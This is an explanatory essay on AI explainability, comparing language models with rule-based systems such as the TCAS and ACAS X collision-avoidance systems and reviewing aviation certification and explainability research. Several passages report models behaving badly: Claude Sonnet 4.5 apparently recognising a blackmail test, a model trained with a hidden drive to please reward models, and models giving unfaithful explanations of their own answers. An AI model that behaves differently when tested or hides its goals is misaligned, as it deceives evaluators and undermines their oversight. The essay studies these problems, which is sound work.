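Amodei and Kroll are partly trying to explain different things. Amodei wants to know how a model's internal computation produces an answer, whereas Kroll wants to know what a system is for, why its owners think it works, and how well it does. A hospital might be able to explain why it bought a network that reads X-rays and how often the network misses pneumonia, but not why it missed a particular patient's pneumonia.

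Each also concedes part of the other's case. Kroll accepts that learned systems are generally difficult to understand mechanistically. Amodei notes that people understand economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain in principle but not in detail. Another precedent is general anaesthetics, which doctors have used since the 1840s even though researchers still do not fully know how they make a patient unconscious. AI is more unusual because its makers can read every number in the system and still not know how it works.

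They still disagree about where opacity comes from. Kroll attributes it to the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects. This fits Horizon, where Fujitsu had the error log and the sub-postmasters did not. But it does not account for why Anthropic's researchers, who had full access to the model, could not satisfactorily explain most of its answers with circuit tracing. Kroll could reply that a company still chooses to release a product it cannot explain, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible but does not help anyone explain the model's answers.

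Kroll and Amodei also disagree about how much testing can achieve. Kroll thinks careful validation matters far more than detailed explanations of how a system works. Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Kroll says reviewers should reject the model, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. But the reviewers first have to discover that it relies on clothes, which is easy if "clothing" is one of its inputs and harder if it receives photographs. Amodei says testing is unreliable when the fault is deceit, and compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

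Testing can also be difficult when nobody is being deceptive. The Large Hadron Collider detects about 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Creel reports that physicists have considered using neural networks for this, and that some called the prospect "a nightmare". They can test a network on simulated collisions, but they can't examine the real ones it discards.

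Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, separates three sources of opacity that are easily confused. The first is secrecy by companies and governments. The second is that many people lack the technical knowledge to understand what they are shown. The third arises in machine learning, and is a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and human-scale reasoning (quoted in Creel). Training reduces errors but does not favour solutions that a person could follow.

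Disclosure can end secrecy, and teaching or a good interpreter can help people who lack technical knowledge. To find out whether a problem is special to learned models, it therefore helps to imagine an expert who has every document, line of code and weight, and to ask what she still could not explain.

### A collision-avoidance system with no written rules

Two aircraft systems do the same job, one with written rules and one without, so comparing them can address part of this question. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes its basic rules. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths forward in straight lines. If these paths would soon bring the aircraft too close together, it predicts the effect of a climb and of a descent,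 assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough.

Designers added many more rules to TCAS to handle poor sensor readings and changing situations. Katz and colleagues say that altering any of these rules can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. An engineer can therefore read every rule without knowing what changing one would do.

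The rules also depended on assumptions about how pilots behave. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew, but its rules did not allow a reversal in that situation.

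The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) uses a table of numbers instead of rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how the system's developers produced the table. They specified how likely pilots and aircraft are to behave in various ways, and which instructions the system can give. They also set a penalty for each bad outcome, very large for a near collision and small for disturbing the pilots with an instruction. A program then calculated the expected penalty for every instruction in every situation.

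In the version that tells pilots to climb or descend, five quantities define a situation: the difference in height between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous instruction, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of situations at up to 10 million. An ordinary desktop computer could calculate the table in about 10 minutes.

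The program starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision costs 10,000 and an instruction costs 10. Another aircraft is approaching at the same height. The program has already calculated the costs for a few seconds later. If the aircraft have drifted apart by then, the cost will be 0. If they are still level with each other, the best instruction will cost 30, of which 10 is for the instruction and 20 is for a remaining 0.2% risk of a near collision. If there is a 60% chance that they drift apart, waiting costs

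0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.

An immediate climb has a penalty of 24, made up of 10 for the instruction, 10 for a 0.1% risk of a near collision, and 4 for the chance of having to reverse the instruction later. The program stores both figures in the table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the penalties once a second and picks the action with the lowest penalty, so here it would wait. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the penalties over all the situations the aircraft might be in, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

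### How people explained and approved the table

This kind of delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. In charts of a simplified version of ACAS X, they noticed a small notch where the system delayed an alert even though the other aircraft was at nearly the same height. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that waiting can avoid an alert that is unnecessary or sends the pilot the wrong way. In the worked example, ACAS X would order an immediate climb only if the chance of the two aircraft staying level with each other were above 80%.

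The charts also showed no alerts in the last five seconds before a possible collision. The developers suspected that this came from their assumption that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, which would make a later alert useless. When they allowed for immediate responses, the alerts moved closer to the collision, as they expected. They could run this counterfactual test of the design quickly because they could calculate a new table in minutes.

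They explained a weakness in a similar way. In simulated approaches to parallel runways, an early version gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS did, because the developers' model of how aircraft behave did not include such approaches. An engineer could not have discovered this by studying individual entries in the table.

Developers and outside teams also tested the system's behaviour:

- They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters and generated many more from statistical models of air traffic.
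- Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treated prototypes as closed boxes and used a learning program to search for the likeliest ways to reach a near collision. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not.
- Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, sorted simulated near collisions into groups with decision trees that people could read, so that each group came with an explanation.
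- Pilots flew 279 scripted encounters and later used the system for nine months on ordinary flights, which showed that some of the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed adjusting.

RTCA and EUROCAE, which also developed DO-178C, then published a standard for the system after regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions reached a consensus. Aviation authorities must still approve the equipment and its installation. ACAS X also transmits a report whenever it tells a pilot to manoeuvre, so researchers can look for problems in service. Katz and colleagues see its approval as a significant step towards regulators accepting more complex decision-making systems.

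ACAS X falls between a conventional system and a learned model. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes the system as machine learning, but the system's table comes partly from data and partly from probabilities and penalties that people wrote down.

| | TCAS | ACAS X | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | The rules | Situations, probabilities and costs | The network's layout and the training procedure |
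| What one stored number means | A limit or setting in a rule | The expected cost of one instruction in one situation | Usually nothing by itself |
| How to test why the system behaves as it does | Change a rule and run simulations | Change an assumption and recalculate | Alter the trained network, or train another at great expense |

A system without written rules can therefore still be fairly easy to explain. ACAS X is easier to explain partly because each of its numbers has a known meaning and people can state what its table is supposed to minimise.

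Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate the table, because a network takes up less memory (*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, 2021). Unlike the table's entries, the network's weights do not correspond to particular situations. Engineers can still use mathematical tools to check, for example, that the network always outputs an instruction to climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below the pilot's. But they can only check properties that they can state in terms of the inputs, and nobody has found an equally precise definition of an accurate summary or harmless advice.

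### Problems that conventional systems share

Secrecy is a problem with other systems too, as Horizon showed. The imagined expert with access to everything would not face it with either kind of system.

A system's size makes it less difficult to explain than it seems to. A language model has billions of weights, far more than the millions of lines of code that engineers searched after the Ohio blackout. But the ACAS X table is also far too large to read, since reading 10 million situations at one a second would take almost four months. An engineer doesn't need to read it all, because she can look up the situation she is interested in and knows what the numbers there mean. Size makes a system hard to explain when engineers don't know where to look, which happens in large conventional programs too but is much more common in neural networks.

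Interactions between parts also make both AI and other systems hard to explain. People wrote every trading program involved in the flash crash, yet regulators could not say how much each had contributed. A neural network has far more interactions between its parts, and researchers often cannot say what those parts are. But researchers have the whole network in one file, whereas no regulator has ever had all the programs in a market.

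Rare triggers also occur in all kinds of systems, as Qantas 72 and the NATS failure showed. Language models accept almost any text, so they have many more possible triggers, and some users look for them on purpose. Amodei says that the only way to find a "jailbreak", an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, is by trying. But once someone has found a trigger, it is often easier to study in a model than in an aircraft, because researchers can submit the same text again. Similar methods can work for both. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers have taken the search technique that found likely failures in ACAS X and extended it to language models.

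### Missing specifications and parts that nobody designed

Conventional systems can have incomplete specifications. NATS had a guide that would have prevented its failure, but had not turned every step into a formal requirement. An engineer who finds a gap like this can usually fill it, because a person can write down the missing rule.

Developers often use learned models because they cannot write the rules themselves. Nobody has produced complete instructions for recognising a pedestrian from camera images, in any clothing, posture or light. Developers can still specify results, such as how many pedestrians the system may miss in a test, and publish documents describing how a language model should behave. But engineers cannot trace the weights back to these specifications, so if a network mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle, they can show that the result is wrong but not which step departed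 from the design. This problem is much greater for learned models than for conventional ones, and it may be permanent for tasks like recognising pedestrians.

Some earlier systems also lacked human-designed parts. Creel describes genetic programming, in which a computer assembles programs from small pieces of code, keeps the ones that perform best, swaps pieces between them and makes random changes. The resulting program may consist of ordinary instructions and still follow an algorithm nobody understands. Climate models that scientists have patched for decades can also become too tangled for anyone to follow as a whole.

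However, the climate modellers know which part of the program represents clouds, because they put it there. Greif uses the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Boge associates the second kind of ignorance especially with machine learning, because nobody chose the features that the model learned. Greif points out that all computer models have a related difficulty. A computer's basic operations can represent anything, so they do not resemble clouds or any other particular subject. In a conventional program, though, the programmer decides what each variable stands for and can document it.

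Researchers have to work out what a learned model's parts are after it has been trained. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3%. The total is a guess, and some of the features may not be meaningful. Still, no document or person could tell the imagined expert what the parts are, and this is the strongest evidence for Amodei's side. Biologists have always had to study organisms this way, but engineers have seldom had to study their own machines like this.

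### False explanations and recognised tests

Conventional systems give false information about themselves too. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, and Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. But an engineer can trace such a display to its source, because somebody connected it to a particular signal or calculation. MYCIN even printed the rules it was actually using.

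A language model can produce a new explanation for every question, including ones its developers never expected, and the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one. A fluent explanation may also persuade people more than a fault code does. Kroll warns that people tend to trust answers from machines and that a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

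This problem is new for machines, but it was already known in people. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Similarly, the language models that favoured answer (A) because of its position in earlier examples did not mention this in their explanations.

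Conventional software has also behaved differently during tests. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests, partly from the steering wheel's movement, and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the function that recognised tests, so some people knew about it and an expert with the code could find it. Nobody wrote such a function for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's evidence that the model recognised the blackmail test is not conclusive, because suppressing the model's internal patterns could have had other effects. But if Anthropic is right, the model learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, which is new.

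Kroll recommends testing systems before release and also measuring them in actual use, which is how researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. Measuring in use works for faults that appear often and do limited harm each time, but it is a poor way to learn that an AI agent will do something catastrophic, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe. Amodei has a good case for looking inside the model to find such faults, if the methods become reliable enough. In 2025 he expected this to take five to ten years.

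### Ways in which AI is easier to explain

A researcher with a model's weights can read every number in it, copy it, rerun it from the same point and change one part at a time. Amodei describes how Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Nobody can copy the Spanish power grid and rerun the morning of the 28 April 2025 blackout with one generator's settings changed. Amodei also notes that data is much easier to collect from artificial neural networks than from brains.

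These advantages set AI apart from markets, grids and people more than from other software, since engineers can also replay and edit an ordinary program. They also help explain what a trained model does more than why training made it that way. To find out whether one set of training texts caused a behavior, a developer might have to retrain the model without them. For a large model, this can take months and cost many millions of dollars, compared with ten minutes for the ACAS X table.

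Most people who use a large commercial model have none of this access. The model runs on the company's computers, and customers can only send it text and receive text back. They can vary their questions but cannot read or change the weights. The company may also replace or withdraw the version that gave a disputed answer.

A language model may give different answers to exactly the same question. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. Engineers could make this choice reproducible, as Kroll recommends, by saving the random numbers.

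They would also have to control the order of the calculations, because computers round their results. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 101. A busy server may group its calculations differently each time, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which of two words the model chooses. Everything the model writes afterwards may then be different. Companies can prevent this, but doing so may make the service slower.

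A live agent's actions are even harder to repeat. Suppose an agent reads a web page, sends an email and acts on the reply. To rerun this, an investigator needs the page as it was and a person or program that answers the email in the same way. If she has logs of everything the agent received, she can replay one decision and test what influenced it. But once a change makes the agent send a different email, the recorded reply no longer fits. Markets can't be rerun for the same reason. AI's advantages for explanation therefore depend heavily on what the company saved and who is given access to it.

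### Should algorithms have to explain more than people do?

Since people also give false reasons for what they do, some philosophers ask whether it is fair to demand more from algorithms. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this is a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too and people usually accept the kind of reasons they give one another without asking what happened in the brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that some situations, such as automated transport, justify a higher standard for algorithms.

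When MYCIN's developers asked physicians to justify the rules they followed, some could not, which supports the case for holding algorithms and people to the same standard of explanation. A stricter standard for algorithms could also do harm if it led a hospital to keep using a less accurate human procedure merely because nobody expected an explanation of it.

On the other side, a single model may make decisions for millions of people, so one hidden fault can affect far more of them than one loan officer's prejudice. A good explanation of the fault also lets the developer correct every copy. The higher standard of explanation may even be easier to meet for AI, because a tester can give a model the same application 1,000 times with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier ones.

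How much explanation to require depends on who it is for. A rejected loan applicant needs accurate, specific reasons whether the decision came from a person or a model, and Regulation B already requires them in both cases. The engineer responsible for the model needs to know more about how it works than anyone needs to know about a loan officer's brain, because she can use that knowledge to fix the model.

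## What should explainability research cover and aim at?

Because people need different explanations, researchers disagree about whose needs should come first. Some would widen the field from AI to all software, and others would judge every explanation by whether it helps someone do a task. Critics of the field want proof that a system is reliable before they ask how it works. Many neural network researchers reply that good behaviour can be misleading, so researchers must keep studying how these systems work internally.

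### Explaining all software

Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, asked 84 people about the three programs each had used most recently. In earlier studies, people had tended to say yes when researchers asked directly whether they wanted an explanation. This survey instead asked what had confused or frustrated them and what they still wanted to know. The researchers found 315 needs for explanation in the answers:

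| What needed explaining | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the program | 50.5% | How to sort emails into folders automatically |
| What the program did or would do | 30.2% | Why the events in a shared calendar were inaccessible |
| Special terms and features | 8.6% | What "experimental sharpening" means |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which personal data the program stores |
| The layout of the screen | 3.5% | Why some functions moved after an update |

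Only 15 of the 315 needs, or 4.8%, concerned an algorithm or its output, which most research on explainable AI tries to explain. The kinds of needs also varied by type of software. For office and creative software, three-quarters of the needs were about how to use it. For messaging and information software, about one in seven concerned privacy or security.

Droste and colleagues recruited people through sites such as LinkedIn and their university's noticeboard, so the sample does not represent the public. They ran the survey in early 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and asked about everyday programs, so we can learn little from the results about language models or about what pilots and accident investigators need. The shares measure how often a need came up, not how much it mattered. Someone may wonder about email filters every week and about a refused loan once in ten years, but care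 far more about the loan.

Researchers who want to widen the field treat explainability as a requirement that a customer can write into a contract and a tester can check. NATS, for example, could have required its flight-plan program to log which plan it was processing whenever it stopped. When the program stopped in August 2023, the engineers had no such entry and wrongly ruled out a single bad plan as the cause.

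Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, offer developers a way to find such requirements in advance. They distinguish four situations:

| Situation | Who needs the explanation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use the system | User | How it works in general |
| Using it | User | One case, while the system is running |
| Finding a fault | Expert | One case, afterwards |
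| Validating the system | Expert | How it works in general |

In one example from Sadeghi and colleagues, a man called Bob switches on his dishwasher at 7 pm, but it does not start. He has forgotten that he once told his smart home to save electricity between 6 and 9 pm. Nothing is broken, and one sentence on his phone would be enough to explain the delay. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that people need explanations more when the behaviour is complex or rare, or when mistakes have serious consequences.

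The example includes a phone because the dishwasher may have no screen. Leue and colleagues therefore separate the system that explains from the system it explains. They also want common standards, so that auditors can check whether a product's explanations are adequate. Dominik and Drechsler have tried their method, which produces explanations from written scenarios, on a computer processor. There it explains exceptions, the events that make a processor interrupt its normal work. Designers can use the method before the processor exists, because it needs only the scenarios.

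The best argument for widening the field is that ordinary software has done great harm for lack of explanations that engineers already knew how to provide. Horizon, for example, contained no learned model, and the explanations sub-postmasters needed were an error log and a record of remote changes.

The main objection is that researchers would neglect the field's hardest problem. Explaining how to set an email filter only requires someone to write down the steps, but nobody yet knows how to explain most of a language model's answers. If half of all needs concern how to use a program, researchers might spend their time on better help pages. The international standards bodies limited their technical specification on explainability to machine learning and AI (ISO/IEC, 2025).

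This objection is convincing for research on neural networks, which needs its own methods. It is weaker for requirements and standards, because developers of either kind of system have to decide who will need what information, when they will need it, and which records it will come from.

### Testing explanations on people

Kroll proposes judging explanations by whether they help a person and a machine, working together, do a particular task better. Few researchers check this. Ashley Suh and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Their broad search must have included many papers that proposed no new explanation method. Meike Nauta and colleagues (2023) looked at about 300 papers from major AI conferences that did propose one. One in five tested the method on users, and one in three evaluated it only with selected examples.

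Existing tests are discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much results normally vary. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

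Max Schemmer and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2022 with a smaller set of studies. People who received an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people without AI, but no better than people who received only the predictions. If a study leaves out this last group, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the prediction.

An experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) suggests why explanations add so little. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and either accepts it or chooses the opposite:

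| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts (of 80) | 70 | 75 |
| Wrong answers she accepts (of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| Her correct decisions | 70 + 8 = 78 | 75 + 3 = 78 |

She now accepts 92 answers instead of 82 and would probably report more trust in the AI, but she makes as many mistakes as before. If she had accepted every answer, she would have got 80 right.

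Even a model simple enough to read does not always help. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who saw a formula with only two factors were better at predicting the model's estimates, but their own estimates were no more accurate. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them. A loan officer with a readable scorecard could overlook an odd application for the same reason.

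Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, people who also saw the suggested route accepted fewer wrong answers, because following the route is much quicker than solving the maze. A heat map of a lung doesn't give a doctor a similarly quick way to check the AI's answer.

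Task performance is a suitable measure of explanations for a pilot, doctor or loan officer who must decide whether to follow a system's recommendation. It has serious gaps as a measure for the whole field. Most experiments are short and use paid volunteers, who may behave differently from a doctor with a year's experience of the same system. An explanation can also improve decisions without being true. If an AI is often wrong, for example, an invented warning might make people usefully cautious. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately. Task performance also doesn't apply to CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, because he wanted to contest the credit model's result and was not working with the model.

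### Evidence of reliability first

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method has achieved it. People usually want it for some further purpose, such as showing that a decision is justified or that a system does not discriminate. If they can achieve that purpose another way, they don't need to interpret the algorithm. She says researchers who call opacity the problem are mistaking one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem.

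Kroll gives an example that supports her. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone under arrest will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica compared the program's ratings with what later happened. Among people who were not arrested again, the program had wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica needed only inputs, ratings and outcomes to find this. An explanation of one person's rating would not have revealed it, because the pattern appears only across a group.

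Kroll therefore wants policy to make the organisation that runs a system state its assumptions, which alternatives it rejected, and why it considers the system good enough, rather than explain each output. The organisation should then keep measuring the results, because a model that was accurate last year may become inaccurate as the world changes.

Aviation regulators are trying a version of this. Under DO-178C, an engineer can trace code to a written requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, acknowledges that this link breaks when a computer produces the detailed design from data. The usual measure of test coverage fails too. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some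 degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

EASA proposed "learning assurance" as a replacement in a concept paper in March 2024. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and record how they produced each version of the model. They then test the model on separate data and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. An engineer investigating a fault can trace the model back to its data and training run, but still can't trace a particular weight to a reason.

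The US approach starts from individual products. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, in place of a slower conventional calculation. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the data and training, and test results. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules. They deliberately chose an easy case. The function is only at Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

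Neither EASA's concept paper nor the draft standard would allow learned components at Levels A and B on aircraft. EASA's reason is that it has little operating experience and lacks accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. Simple statistics show how hard they are. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about

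3 / 3,000 = 1 time in 1,000.

To show by testing alone that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without one, or more than 340,000 years. Conventional software cannot pass such a test either, which is one reason engineers also rely on requirements, reviews and traceable code.

### The explanations aviation still requires

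EASA puts great weight on reliability, but it also calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. A pilot needs enough information to anticipate and understand the system's actions during the flight. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need much more detail about the inside of the model, but they have more time to study it. EASA also expects the system to record data for investigators.

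Bezzecchi and colleagues list heat maps among the techniques that could meet these requirements for systems that analyse images. Regulators would have to be careful with them, since some hardly depend on what the network has learned. If developers cannot explain a model well enough, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. They might, for instance, add a conventional program that rejects dangerous outputs.

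The draft standard requires less. Its first edition leaves out human factors, which include most of what pilots need to know, and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The committee received about 1,800 comments in one ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's list of deliverables gave a target of 31 December 2026.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation. In a paper for a conference that month, EASA (2026) said the level of explanation should be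 "fit for the safety and operational context", and warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A newer draft of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, also covers systems that operate with a person present only remotely or not at all. There may be nobody available to receive an explanation during such a flight, so the records kept for investigators will matter more.

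Evidence of reliability is most useful to a regulator or buyer deciding whether to allow a system into service. Its main weakness is that it covers only the conditions someone thought to include. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA makes the definition of operating conditions central but gives developers no guidance on how to write one. The A330 and A340 had flown for millions of hours before two data spikes occurred 1.2 seconds apart on Qantas 72. Also, if a language model recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, more tests of the same kind would produce more misleading evidence.

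### How much to understand inside a model

Amodei and other interpretability researchers want to look inside models mainly because tests can mislead in this way. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether looking inside helps people find a hidden fault, using the model they had trained to please reward models. Four teams tried to find the fault without being told what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. This is some evidence that access to the inside helps, but the successful teams could also search the training data, which described the supposed biases, so the experiment cannot show how much interpretability contributed.

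Researchers disagree about how completely they need to understand a model. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided. They doubt that anyone can compress the workings of a large model into something a person can grasp, and recommend studying broad patterns of activity instead. The same month, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He still considers it useful as one safeguard among several, since tests of behaviour are not reliable enough either.

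His team had already found sparse autoencoders, which are related to the network used in circuit tracing, disappointing. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reported on their attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. They compared detectors built from the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using requests already labelled as harmful or harmless. The probe did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data.

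In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures progress on a concrete task. As an example, it cited Anthropic's work on models recognizing that they are being tested, which did not require a full account of how the model works.

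Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month with a defence of full understanding. He pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including his own team's. The team had trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They could isolate the few parts that, for example, made a model close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. But these models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. The team had also not managed to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and commercial models have thousands of times as many.

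For now the evidence favours partial tools. Circuit tracing and Anthropic's newer lens each reveal only a small part of what happens in a model, yet researchers used both to predict correctly how some answers would change. Researchers can also test a partial tool on people doing a task, as Marks and colleagues did. However, a probe finds only what someone has trained it to find, and does not explain what it finds. Developers worried about faults that nobody has imagined need a more complete picture, which is the best reason to keep funding the ambitious work even if it takes many years.

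The drawback is that few people benefit directly. A map of a model's circuits would be useless to a pilot with seconds to decide, and most customers cannot obtain the weights.

### Who needs which kind of research

The disagreement is less sharp when each aim is matched to a person and a decision:

| Aim of the research | Whom it helps most | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| Make explanation a requirement for all software | Users, maintenance staff and people the system affects | What to do next, or whether to contest a result |
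| Improve performance on a task | Someone with an AI recommendation | Whether to follow it |
| Provide evidence of reliability | Regulator or buyer | Whether to allow the system into service |
| Understand the model's internals | Developer, or an investigator with access | Whether to trust good test results, and what to repair |

One system may need several kinds of explanation. The pilot who uses Collins Aerospace's altitude network must decide whether to accept its advice, and the FAA must decide whether to allow the network in flight. Neither needs a complete account of the network's neurons, because a bad recommendation does little harm and the pilot can reject it. An AI agent that can break into other companies' computers may need a fuller explanation, because its developer may not get a second chance after a failure.

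The refused loan applicant is the easiest to forget. If a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants, that might satisfy a regulator, but 5,000 of every 100,000 decisions would be wrong, and the applicant wants to know whether hers is one of them. To find out, she needs a true reason that she can check against her own records, and she will get one only if the lender made such reasons a requirement when it chose the model.
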